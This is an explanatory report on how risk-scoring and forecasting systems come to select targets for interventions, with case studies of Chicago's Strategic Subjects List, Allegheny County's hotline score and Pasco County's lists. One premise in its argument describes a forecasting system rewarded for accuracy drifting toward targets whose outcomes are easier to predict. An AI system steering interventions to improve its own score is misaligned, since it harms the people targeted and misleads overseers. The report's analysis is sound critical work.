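# How forecasting models that recommend interventions can end up selecting real-world targets

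## Forecasts, recommended interventions and targets

Forecasting models that recommend interventions are computer systems that estimate the chance of some harm and suggest whom or what to act on to prevent it. Courts, hospitals, child-welfare offices, police forces and armies use them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the United States population lives where judges have such a tool available when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Designers mostly intend the output to inform an official's decision, but in practice it can come to determine whom officials visit, investigate, arrest or bomb.

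In 2013, the Chicago police department drew up a list of 426 people at high risk of gun violence, with the help of a model that estimated who was likely to become a homicide victim. The list was meant for prevention, but the department told Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, who evaluated the scheme in *Predictions put into practice* (2016), that officers looked at the people on it as possible suspects after a shooting. The department was therefore using a forecast made for prevention to investigate crimes, although the model held no information about who had fired a gun in any particular shooting.

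A forecast, or prediction, is a statement about an outcome not yet known, usually given as a probability. A risk score is a number used to rank people, places or objects by their forecast chance of a bad outcome. A threshold is the score above which a candidate goes forward for action. An intervention is any action someone takes on a person or thing because of a forecast, from an offer of help to an air strike. A target is the person, place or object that receives the intervention, and target selection is the process that determines which candidates become targets.

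"Target" is a military term, and militaries use it a little differently from this report. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes targeting as "selecting and prioritising targets" and matching a response to each. Its definition of a target includes people, objects and areas, and covers both lethal and non-lethal action. The United States entered a reservation because its own doctrine counts only entities that perform a function for the threat. Both definitions include things that a force is only considering, which are still candidates in the vocabulary above. NATO's doctrine also warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack.

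### Three kinds of output

Model outputs that look alike can mean different things. The simplest output is a forecast of what will happen if nothing changes. Liu and colleagues write X for what an institution knows about a person and Y for the outcome, so the forecast is E[Y | X], the average outcome among people with those characteristics. For a yes-or-no outcome, this average is the probability of a yes.

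A forecast of what will happen "if nothing changes" assumes that people will keep getting the treatment they have been getting, and this can mislead badly. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimated the risk of death among hospital patients with pneumonia, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk. This was right in the sense that they had done well in the past, but they had done well because hospitals had given them intensive care. A doctor who sent them home because of the score would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

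The doctor needed a conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if someone takes a given action. Suppose Y(1) is the outcome with the action and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Each person then has two forecasts, E[Y(1) | X] and E[Y(0) | X], and the difference between them is the expected effect of acting.

Changing an input to an ordinary model does not reliably show what would happen under a different decision. van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with a New Zealand model of heart disease. For a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. If the input is changed to say she does not take medication, the risk falls to 8%. The pills are very unlikely to cause the difference. Doctors had probably prescribed them to people with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model left out. A sound conditional forecast needs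 either a randomised trial or the assumption that past decision-makers did not act on relevant information missing from the data. That assumption fails if, for example, a judge was swayed by a defendant's manner in court and the data do not record it.

The remaining kind of output is a recommended plan, a rule that assigns an action to each candidate. Liu and colleagues write it as π(X). Besides forecasts, a plan requires someone to specify how bad each outcome is, what the action costs and how much of it is available. The most common plan is the threshold rule, which assigns the action to every candidate whose risk exceeds some level t. An organisation may set t by its budget, or by weighing false alarms against missed cases.

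The threshold rule turns a plain forecast into a plan without using a conditional forecast. Suppose treatment would cut one patient's risk from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 5%. If only one can be treated, a rule based on risk selects the first patient, while a rule based on treatment effect selects the second. There can be good reasons to put the worst-off first, but Liu and colleagues find that most systems in practice choose targets using a forecast fitted to all past data, without explicitly accounting for which interventions people had received.

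Military software mixes these outputs freely. Much of it belongs to the class of decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers data and offers assessments or recommendations to a person who formally decides. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed a sample of mostly American products and sorted the proposed tasks under three headings:

- **Situational awareness**, such as mapping friendly and enemy forces or spotting odd ship movements.
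- **Planning and execution**, which includes choosing targets for artillery and pairing them with weapons.
- **Prediction**, such as forecasting political instability or the odds that a course of action will succeed.

The products do not fit neatly under these headings. Scale AI, Palantir, Anduril and Rebellion Defense, all American defence suppliers, each advertised an awareness tool that also supported planning or predicted outcomes. In some early demonstrations, a single chat assistant identified enemy units, drafted courses of action and sent commands to a remote vehicle. A commander who buys an awareness tool may therefore also get a system that recommends actions, and Probasco and colleagues worry that users will apply such a tool to tasks nobody has tested it on.

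Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, draw a further distinction within decision support, between software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets. They think software that nominates targets is more dangerous, because it lets people offload the choice of whom to kill. But they concede that both kinds can make exactly the same mistakes. An analysis tool that wrongly labels a van as a rocket launcher has already gone much of the way towards nominating it as a target.

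### One turn of the cycle

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, its call workers have had a risk score to help them decide which calls to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the system in enough detail to trace a case through it.

Developers joined the county's records of calls from April 2010 to July 2014 to files on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health, and used them to build two models. One estimates the chance that the county will later remove a child from home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will call about the child again. Software then sorts these probabilities into twenty ranked bands and shows the call worker the highest band that any child in the case reaches on either model.

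If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen displays the label "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves. If the worker sends the case for investigation, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to offer services. The county records the result in its files.

When developers retrain, they fit the later model to files of this kind. Liu and colleagues describe the same process in general terms, with a database of past decisions and outcomes feeding a new model, which informs new decisions. This makes a feedback loop possible, in which actions prompted by forecasts change the data behind later forecasts. In Allegheny, one of the two forecast outcomes, removal from home, follows an investigation, so the county's own choices partly determine what is recorded. Chicago's records were similar. The Chicago Office of Inspector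 General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the scores drew on arrests, including arrests that never led to a conviction, and that from March 2015 officers were writing the scores into arrest reports.

### When does a system select?

Officials often answer that the software only advises. That claim is hard to assess unless "select" is defined more precisely. Under a counterfactual test, the system selected a target if a different output would have led to someone else being targeted, given the same staff, budget and pool of candidates. The system selected nobody if the same people would have received the intervention whatever the output, and it selected all the targets if a different output would have changed every one of them, although people still chose the pool.

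When a weather forecast puts a hurricane's landfall on one stretch of coast, officials evacuate the towns there. Had it put the landfall 150 kilometres to the north, they would have evacuated other towns. The forecast therefore selects which towns are evacuated, although it recommends nothing and no one would call it a targeting system. Officials have good reason to rely on it, because weather follows physical laws that forecasters understand fairly well, and forecasters have instruments everywhere. Probasco and colleagues use weather as their example of a forecast that has earned trust, at least up to a week or so ahead, and contrast it with forecasts of human behaviour.

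A benefits office might have the staff for 200 fraud inquiries a month and open them on the claimants with the 200 highest fraud scores. If one of those claimants had a low enough score, the inquiry letter would go to someone else. The score therefore almost completely determines who is selected, even if an official signs each letter.

A map that only displays known sites is harder to classify. If staff compiled the list of sites themselves and would have worked from it anyway, they selected the targets when they made the list, and the map played no part in the selection. But the map starts to select targets if it hides sites below some level of confidence, colours a few of them red, or is the only place where a busy officer ever sees them, because a different display would then have led to different targets.

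The test also helps assess a proposal from Probasco and colleagues. They suggest that instead of announcing a 90% chance of an uprising, a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They count the first as prediction and the second as awareness. The second wording states more accurately where the number comes from, and it may well make a commander think harder. But if the commander would send the same patrol to the same district after either message, the new wording has not changed the selection.

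Most real systems change who is selected in some cases but not all, and data from Allegheny allow a rough measurement of this effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the score. Workers continued to send about 45% of calls for investigation, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could, but they chose different ones. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose true removal score was 18 or more, and fell among cases with low and moderate scores. Some families therefore got a visit that they would not otherwise have had, and others were spared one. The comparison was not an experiment, but there was no apparent change in policy or in the type of call at that date. It also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the rule about supervisors.

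The same study shows that the score had limited influence on workers' decisions. Because of a technical fault, workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The rates would have been equal if workers had simply followed the displayed score, so they evidently used other information too.

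The test shares a known weakness with other counterfactual accounts of causation. If an analyst would have picked the same building unaided, the test implies that the machine did not select it, even if the staff acted on the machine's nomination. Applying the test to a whole list over several months mostly solves this problem, because two methods rarely produce identical lists.

The test does not require a system to have aims or to act alone. The Allegheny tool has no aims and cannot send anyone to a family's door. An autonomous weapon, which Wood and colleagues define as one that selects and engages targets without human input at the time, would easily meet the test, but so would a column of figures that a clerk reads from the top. Selection in this sense means influencing which targets are chosen, and responsibility stays with the people who act.

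### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that forecasts end up choosing targets runs through six premises, one for each step on the way.

1. **Ranking.** Organisations can act on only some candidates, so they order them by score and act on those at the top or above a threshold.
2. **Change of use.** Once a ranking exists, officials put it to purposes other than the original one, including harsher ones.
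3. **Records.** Interventions leave records about the people and places that received them, and developers fit later models to those records.
4. **Outcomes.** Interventions alter the outcomes themselves, so a forecast can bring about or avert the thing it forecast.
5. **Incentives.** Developers reward forecasting systems for accuracy, and a system whose forecasts steer interventions can score better when those interventions fall on targets whose outcomes are easier to predict.
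6. **Approval.** The person who formally decides sees mainly what the system puts forward, and accepts most of it.

The system's output largely determines who or what becomes a target, even where its designers meant it only to inform.

The fourth premise describes performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about or the population it is made for. The fifth concerns proper scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts so that honest reporting scores best. That guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect what happens, so it does not hold under performative prediction.

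The premises about ranking and approval would be enough to support the conclusion for a single round of decisions. Change of use affects what then happens to the people on the list, and the two premises about records and outcomes explain how one round can shape the next. Unlike the others, the premise about incentives concerns how selection may drift in a direction that nobody chose. A training process that keeps whatever scored well is enough to cause this, without any scheming by the model.

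The argument looks weakest at the approval step. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would support the sixth premise, but Allegheny's call workers showed fairly little of it. They investigated only 66% of the cases the screening tool labelled mandatory.

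## How a risk score becomes a list of people to act on

A risk score ranks people, but someone still has to decide how far down the ranking to go. In most organisations, the number of staff determines the cutoff.

Suppose a city scores 100,000 residents for the chance that they will seriously injure someone in the next year, and 100 of them will. The city has staff to visit 1,000 people, so it visits those with the highest scores. The list includes 50 of the 100, along with 950 people who were not going to seriously injure anyone that year. This is still a good forecast for something so rare, since 1,000 residents picked at random would include about one of the 100.

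When a harm is this rare, a small error rate among the many harmless people produces far more names than a high success rate among the few dangerous ones. The model still does very well by common measures, flagging fewer than 1% of the harmless residents (950 out of 99,900) and classifying 99% of all residents correctly. A model that flagged nobody would classify 99.9% correctly.

Now the city doubles its staff and adds the next 1,000 people to its visits. Of these, 15 will injure someone, or 1.5%, compared with 5% of the first thousand. Their scores have not changed; they became targets because the city hired more visitors. If the city had instead visited only people with at least a 3% chance of injuring someone, few of the second thousand would have qualified, however many visitors it employed.

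A fixed cut-off can also cause problems when a score is used in places unlike those it was based on. The Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report in *Against Predictive Optimization* that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The same score therefore means a much lower chance of violence there, and courts that keep the standard cut-off detain too many people. Armies can change cut-offs too, and journalists have reported that Israeli officers did so in Gaza.

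### Setting the cut-off when places are short

Organisations often choose a threshold to meet a statistical goal, such as catching 80% of true cases, without considering how many people they can serve. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse the drawbacks of this approach when a score is used only to prompt people to ask for a service.

In their example, 100 people could use a service that has 20 places. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for a place, or 60% if the system flags them and someone contacts them. The value of serving a person is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model ranks everyone perfectly, and staff hand out places at random among those who ask. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

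| Share flagged | Expected requests | Places filled | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.75 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% leaves five places empty. Flagging 20% fills exactly the number available, but flagging 30% does slightly better because more of the requests come from high-value people and fewer from people who would have asked anyway. Beyond 30%, the newly flagged people are worth less to serve and take places from better candidates. In general, the best policy flags at least enough people to fill the places, and more if that raises the average value of a filled place. With 40 places, it flags the top 60%, so someone ranked fiftieth gets a call that they would not have received in the earlier case with the same score.

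The differences in this example are small, but they were larger in a simulation of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Chan and colleagues used records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds delivered up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold. They also compared two models by AUC, the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random false one. The model with the lower AUC (0.806 against 0.826) delivered up to 22.8% more benefit, because AUC averages over every possible threshold and a hospital uses only a few. These gains depend on how often staff were assumed to respond to alerts.

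The calculation also assumes that the only harm from a false alarm is the place it takes up. If there are enough places for everyone who might ask, the best policy in the model is to flag everyone. That policy is sensible for bedside checks but would be terrible for arrests.

Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asks whether an organisation should spend its next dollar on a better model or on more places in its programme. He compares the gain from a small increase in places with the gain from a small improvement in the forecast. In a simple linear model with normally distributed benefits, the first gain divided by the second is γ/α, where α is the share of the population that the programme can serve and γ is the square root of the share of variation in benefit that the forecast explains. For a programme that serves 1% of people with a forecast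 that explains 1% of the variation, the ratio is 0.1/0.01, or 10. Adding places is then the better use of money unless it costs more than ten times as much as improving the forecast.

Perdomo limits this result to interventions that help most of the people they newly reach. In the city above, doubling the staff may well be worthwhile if they visit people to offer work or counselling. But if they visit with search warrants, doubling the staff means searching 985 more harmless people to find 15 dangerous ones.

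### Highest risk and greatest benefit

Help sometimes benefits people at lower risk more than those at the highest risk, as with the two patients described earlier. If a programme gave all of its 100 places to people like the first patient, whose risk fell by 2 percentage points, it would prevent about 2 harms. It would prevent about 15 if it gave them to people like the second, whose risk fell by 15 points.

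Some decisions do not have this gap. Kleinberg and co-authors made the case for prediction in 2015 with an example, retold by Liu and colleagues, of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. The person needs only a forecast, because taking an umbrella does not affect the rain and everyone knows what an umbrella does when it rains. Kleinberg and co-authors argued that many important policy decisions have this form and called them prediction policy problems. For such decisions, an agency can use its existing records without first running an experiment.

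Whether to prescribe antibiotics depends largely on whether the patient has a bacterial infection, and the prescription does not change whether they had one when they walked in. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*, a study of antibiotic prescribing, scores a policy by α times the number of bacterial infections treated, minus β times the number of prescriptions. Because nobody knows how policymakers would set α and β, the researchers followed Kleinberg and co-authors and looked for policies that use fewer prescriptions than doctors do now but treat as many bacterial infections. Such a policy is an improvement for any positive α and β.

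Kleinberg and co-authors' main example, hip and knee replacement, is less clear. Patients take months to recover, so an operation is largely wasted on someone who dies within the year. Kleinberg and co-authors proposed forecasting deaths between one and twelve months after surgery and giving the riskiest patients' operations to others. According to figures quoted by Wang and colleagues, replacing the riskiest 10% of these patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, would avert 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation.

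Wang and colleagues object that the forecast does not distinguish between patients who have the same risk of death but would gain different amounts from a new joint. Patients recover at different speeds, and some would accept a high risk for the chance of walking without pain. Wang and colleagues concede that the objection is weaker if hospitals use the score only for the riskiest 1% of patients. The forecast is also good evidence about the risk of death, which a surgeon could weigh alongside the patient's wishes.

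Decisions get harder when several actions are available. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a college that wants its first-year students to return for a second year. Midterm grades may predict well who will leave, but they do not show whether a student is failing because of a gap in calculus or because of long hours at a job. Tutoring helps with the first problem and financial aid with the second.

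A perfect forecast of which students will fail can have no value to a college if it doesn't show why they will fail. Suppose a student needs enough preparation and enough time to succeed, each is missing independently with probability 25%, and the college can repair only one of them. Among students who will fail, there is a 3 in 7 chance, about 43%, that only preparation is missing, and the same chance that only time is. Whichever the college repairs, the student will succeed less than half the time. If a repair costs half as much as a success is worth, the college should do nothing.

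Knowing only whether the student has enough preparation would be more useful than the perfect forecast, even though it predicts failure less well. When preparation is missing, tutoring succeeds 75% of the time, which is worth the cost. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that, when outcomes depend on yes-or-no conditions like these, a forecast of the outcome is the best guide to action only if a single action improves the outcome whatever the person's problem.

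The proof assumes that the college knows exactly how each condition affects success. Real agencies rarely know this, so in practice it matters how much they lose by ranking people by risk.

### What the trials found

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) measured this in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, using data from experiments in 2017 and 2018 with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. The colleges sent texts and emails to randomly selected students, reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017, the messages raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%.

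The researchers then asked what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students that year. Picking students at random would have captured half of the total gain. Picking those least likely to apply, the obvious reading of "most at risk", would have captured less than a third, so a competent risk ranking did worse than random selection. Picking those with the largest estimated effects would have captured about 68%, and picking with a simpler model of effects built on top of the baseline forecast would have captured about 75%.

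A reminder is a weak intervention that mainly works on people who are already close to acting. The best-performing model assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. If it multiplies them by 1.5, a student with a 50% chance of applying goes up to 60%, while one with a 5% chance goes up to only about 7%. A stronger intervention, such as an adviser who fills in the form with the student, might well have helped the students with the lowest chances most. The result is evidence against ranking students by need when sending reminders, but it does not necessarily apply to other programmes.

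Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for a more general pattern in five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training and small school classes in the United States, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, though the estimates were too noisy to be sure. The job-training trial showed no such tendency. Ranking people by risk tended to do better than choosing them at random, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped in all five trials.

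The trial of small classes was the only one in which ranking by estimated effect did clearly better than ranking by risk. In the grant and sore throat trials, ranking by risk did at least as well. Those trials had too little data to show who would benefit, and most agencies that try to rank people by estimated effect will probably have the same problem.

Sharma and Wilder also simulated much better estimates by letting the effect-based method use information from people's actual outcomes. The method then did better than ranking by risk in every trial, and in most trials it still did better when the researchers deliberately biased the data. No agency could have that information in advance, so these results are an upper limit on what better estimates could gain. Where effect-based ranking worked at all, a policymaker would usually have preferred to rank by risk only if they valued a gain to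 someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least about 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th.

US unemployment offices have used risk scores to choose which claimants must use job services, giving priority to those likely to stay on benefits longest. Liu and colleagues discuss a study in which a new model predicted the length of claims better than other states' models had. But the predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so the better forecasts did not move the people who would gain most to the front of the queue.

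In Cook County, Illinois, a chart based on the Public Safety Assessment recommended that judges put higher-risk defendants on supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues estimate that monitoring reduced missed court dates somewhat more for riskier defendants, which partly supports the chart. But the estimated reductions were larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants with similar scores. A single cut-off score would therefore impose the same monitoring on people even though it works better for some than for others. Liu and colleagues based their estimates on past decisions, not a trial, and say the results are not enough to support firm policy advice.

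### The broader case against prediction

Wang and colleagues think the trouble goes well beyond choosing the wrong ranking. Their subject is what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to forecast something about individuals and makes decisions about those individuals on that basis. The definition leaves out systems that rank places, such as maps of likely crime. They list seven shortcomings:

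- A good forecast of an outcome may not point to a good action.
- The recorded outcome stands in for what people care about, as when arrests stand in for crimes.
- The people in the training data differ from the people whom the model later scores.
- Many life outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS, a commercial score for criminal defendants, had access to 137 pieces of information, and a simple model with two performed nearly as well.
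- Errors fall unevenly on different groups. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally well calibrated for both cannot also give them equal rates of false alarms.
- People have no workable way to contest a decision, and giving them one would eat up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score, for example by giving more acceptable answers to a questionnaire.

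Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for these shortcomings. Two are the Allegheny child-welfare tool and COMPAS, which forecasts rearrest or a missed court date. HireVue's software forecasts job performance, EAB Navigate forecasts which students will drop out, and Upstart's model forecasts whether borrowers will repay. The others are Facebook's tool for suicide risk, Optum's ImpactPro for medical risk and Velogica for life insurance. They found some evidence of every shortcoming in every system, and concluded that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it.

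The evidence is thinner than that summary suggests. They rate it as only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 pairings of a system with a shortcoming, including all seven for Velogica. They plausibly attribute this to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research, but missing information does not show that a system fails.

Most of the seven points also apply to the alternatives. Judges and caseworkers also rely on misleading records and make uneven errors. Some forecast-based programmes have done well. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout that found weak or no effects. A forecast can be part of a programme that works, but the forecast's accuracy is poor evidence that the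 programme works.

Wang and colleagues offer other ways to choose. One is a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has the same chance of being selected. This suits cases where the model cannot reliably distinguish between candidates, such as people just above and just below a cut-off. Another is to rank broad categories of people by rules that anyone can read. American authorities did this with the first Covid-19 vaccines, putting health workers and older people near the front. The public could argue about the order, and individuals could work out roughly when their turn would come. Such rules are cruder than a score, and organised groups can lobby for a higher place in the order.

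### When ranking by risk is defensible

Ranking people by risk is well justified when one intervention works well for nearly everyone who faces the harm. Liu and colleagues give the example of a programme in Los Angeles County that forecasts who is about to become homeless and offers them a substantial sum to spend on their most pressing need. Someone behind on rent and someone with a broken-down car can both use the money. If it is as effective as the programme's designers hope, most of the problem is finding the people at risk.

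Ranking by risk is also reasonable where evidence shows that benefit rises with risk, at least roughly. Without such evidence, an agency is guessing, and the reminders in New York show that the guess can be worse than choosing people at random. The agency can test the guess in a randomised trial before committing to the ranking.

An agency may also believe, on moral grounds, that the worst-off should come first even if others would gain more, as many people believe about emergency housing. Liu and colleagues accept this reason but want agencies to state it openly rather than present it as efficiency. The figure of 4.5 from Sharma and Wilder's simulation suggests roughly how strong the preference might have to be.

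The moral argument for putting people with the greatest need first applies to offering help, not to detaining or searching people. To justify detaining or searching someone, an agency has to show that doing so would prevent enough harm and that the chance of harm is high enough in that person's case. A place among the top 1,000 scores shows neither, because the agency chose that cutoff to fit its staffing budget.

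## When a list made for prevention is used for enforcement

An agency can take a list of people to help and use it, unchanged, as a list of people to arrest. Critics often call it function creep when someone uses a forecast for a purpose it wasn't made for. The change of use matters because a mistaken arrest does far more harm than a mistaken offer of help.

A list's use can change without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an analyst puts a list of likely shooting victims in a police database so that officers can warn them. A detective with an unsolved shooting searches the database for people connected with gun violence and starts with the names on the list. No rule forbids this, and no one at headquarters has decided to treat likely victims as suspects.

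### The Chicago list of 2013

According to Saunders and colleagues, the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subjects List estimated each person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two counts. One was how many people arrested with them had later died by homicide. The other was how many homicide victims were linked to them indirectly, through someone arrested with both. The model counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight, but neither count measured whether the person had ever been violent.

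A police operations unit then revised the ranking. It planned to give each district the names of its 20 highest-scoring people, plus everyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times that of the general public. But staff also used police intelligence and left out some high scorers, and districts with few high scorers received lower-ranked names. The department issued the final 426 names on 26 March 2013.

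The department considered the people on the list "persons of interest" and told district commanders to act on it, but gave them no specific guidance. Its main advice was to use existing anti-gang programmes where possible. In one district, the commander and a non-profit representative visited people to warn them they were in danger. These visits covered fewer than 5% of those on the list.

To find out what the other districts did, the researchers held 43 interviews with commanders or their deputies, covering all 22 districts. Seven districts sent officers to find people on the list, usually at home. Ten told officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on it, especially someone acting suspiciously, and five did some of both. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers hold commanders to account. About two-thirds never mentioned the list.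 In the nine or so that discussed it, senior officers suggested, among other things, finding ways to detain people on the list for longer, instead of arresting them for minor offences.

The list identified people but specified no service for them, so officers mostly did what they already knew how to do.

### What the evaluation found

Saunders and colleagues first looked at monthly homicides across the city over about ten years. Homicides fell by about 3.9 a month when the list began. But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had begun in each of the previous six months, they found a larger fall every time. The decline had started before the list existed, and they concluded that the list had not added to it.

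They then compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. The department had refused to choose people at random, so the researchers started with 17,754 others who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests and other characteristics. The weighted group was equivalent to 273 people. The people on the list still had higher average risk scores (269 against 209), and the researchers adjusted for this. The table gives the results for the following year. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common among people on the list.

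| Outcome | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for a homicide | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Any of these | 1.18 | 0.58 |

Being on the list did not detectably protect people, but those on it were nearly three times as likely as a matched group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The published standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 6.7 times as likely. Because the study tested five outcomes, one result this strong is only modest evidence of a real difference.

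The department said that officers treated people on the list as possible suspects, and this statement is stronger evidence than the arrest figures that the list's use changed. People on the list were about 50% more likely to have a contact card, which officers fill in after stopping or speaking to someone, but the extra contact explained almost none of the extra arrests. This finding is consistent with the department's account, since a detective can look up a name without meeting anyone. It is also consistent with the operations unit having used its intelligence to pick people who were already more likely to shoot someone.

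Police had some reason to use the list for leads, because victims and perpetrators of gun violence overlap a good deal. Saunders and colleagues accept that the list may have helped police identify more people who had shot someone, and they found no sign that it caused more shootings. But only nine of the 426 people on the list were arrested for a shooting that year, so being on it was very weak evidence against any one of them.

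The study found no significant rise in arrests overall, and most senior officers paid the list little attention. The Verge's *Chicago’s predictive policing tool just failed a major test* (2016) went further than the study, reporting that police were using the list to target people for arrest instead of offering them social services. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, told The Verge that the department had as many as 11 other anti-violence schemes under way and that "the list just got lost." This evidence suggests that the list's use changed more through neglect than by design.

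### How the scores spread

The police replied that the researchers had tested a very early version, and that Version 5, in use by 2016, was much better. Hollywood agreed that it might be. According to the model's developers, 29% of the 400 people a later version ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would be a far better forecast than the first version's. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the department nor its outside evaluators had assessed Versions 2 to 5. Even a more accurate score would not settle what officers should do with it.

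The later versions covered far more people. After a legal battle with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the police released data on 398,684 people, without their names. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) found that 287,404 of them scored above 250, the level at which police said people came to their attention. A department of about 12,000 officers could not have given that many people much attention. Age accounted for roughly 89% of the variation in scores, so the list mostly ranked younger people above older ones.

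The later scores estimated the chance that someone would be involved in a shooting as either victim or offender, without showing which was more likely. The same score could therefore be used to justify protecting a person or pursuing them. A scheme called "custom notifications" tried to do both by sending police officers, social workers and community leaders to visit people, offer help and warn them about prosecution. Posadas reports more than 1,400 visits between 2013 and 2016, though it is unclear how many were prompted by a score. Under the department's order, people who had received a visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

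The Inspector General found that the department also included the scores in its gang strategy, and that district commanders could use them as one of ten criteria for selecting repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. The Inspector General wrote only that commanders "may have" done so, but KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reported that police had used the scores to pick people for targeted busts.

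Scores also reached the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors. Senior police staff wrongly told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access to the scores. People at the outside agencies said they had received no guidelines on using them. The sheriff did use the scores in one voluntary programme that taught anger management and conflict resolution to people in custody, so scores can also be repurposed to help people.

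Many police officers did not know what the scores meant or what they were for. A bureau chief and several commanders thought the department used them only for custom notifications. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, though police records identified 16.3% as confirmed members. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and the department did not monitor who did or why. Posadas reported that officers were told to leave scores out of police reports, yet they had been writing them into arrest reports since 2015.

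The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, about a month after its federal grant ran out. Copies of the scores remained after the closure, and the Inspector General advised the department to remove the scores from its databases and make sure that outside agencies could no longer see them.

### Pasco County's two lists

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept two lists, one intended for enforcement from the start and one it described as a way to help children. For the enforcement list, software gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. According to the Tampa Bay Times' *Pasco’s sheriff created a futuristic program to stop crime before it happens*, a score also rose if someone appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months, analysts chose 100 "prolific offenders" from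 the names the software produced.

Deputies then visited the people on the list, making more than 12,500 checks in about five years. They went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times between September 2019 and January 2020. Former deputies told the newspaper that they had orders to harass people and look for reasons to fine or arrest them. The programme was intended for enforcement from the start. When he launched it in 2011, Sheriff Chris Nocco said that deputies would find likely offenders and "take them out."

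The list of schoolchildren shows a change of use more clearly. Bedi and McGrory (2020), in *Pasco’s sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals*, found that the office combined its own files with data from a school system that tracked grades, attendance and behaviour, and from a state child-welfare database that police could use to investigate child abuse and find missing children. A single D grade, three absences in a quarter or having seen violence at home could each mark a child as "at risk". The office said 420 children were on the list.

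The office told Bedi and McGrory that it used the list only to offer mentoring and resources, and gave fishing trips and free clothes as examples. But in five places, its internal manual described the children as likely future criminals. The manual also encouraged officers based in schools to look for "the seeds of criminal activity" and collect information for investigations. One officer's performance review praised him for filing nearly two dozen reports on conversations with at-risk children.

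The schools superintendent had not known about the list. He said the district's agreement required the sheriff's office to use the data for official law-enforcement purposes, a phrase broad enough to cover a use he had never considered. The documents do not show whether children on the list were arrested more often as a result, since the sheriff's office refused to release the list and did not tell the families.

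The fall in property crime is weak evidence that the sheriff's office's list worked. The office cited a 35.6% drop between 2011 and 2019 to defend its wider programme, but the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation* found similar falls at the area's other large police agencies. The office replied that many of its neighbours used the same approach. Four of the five that the newspaper contacted said they did not use algorithms to pick out priority offenders.

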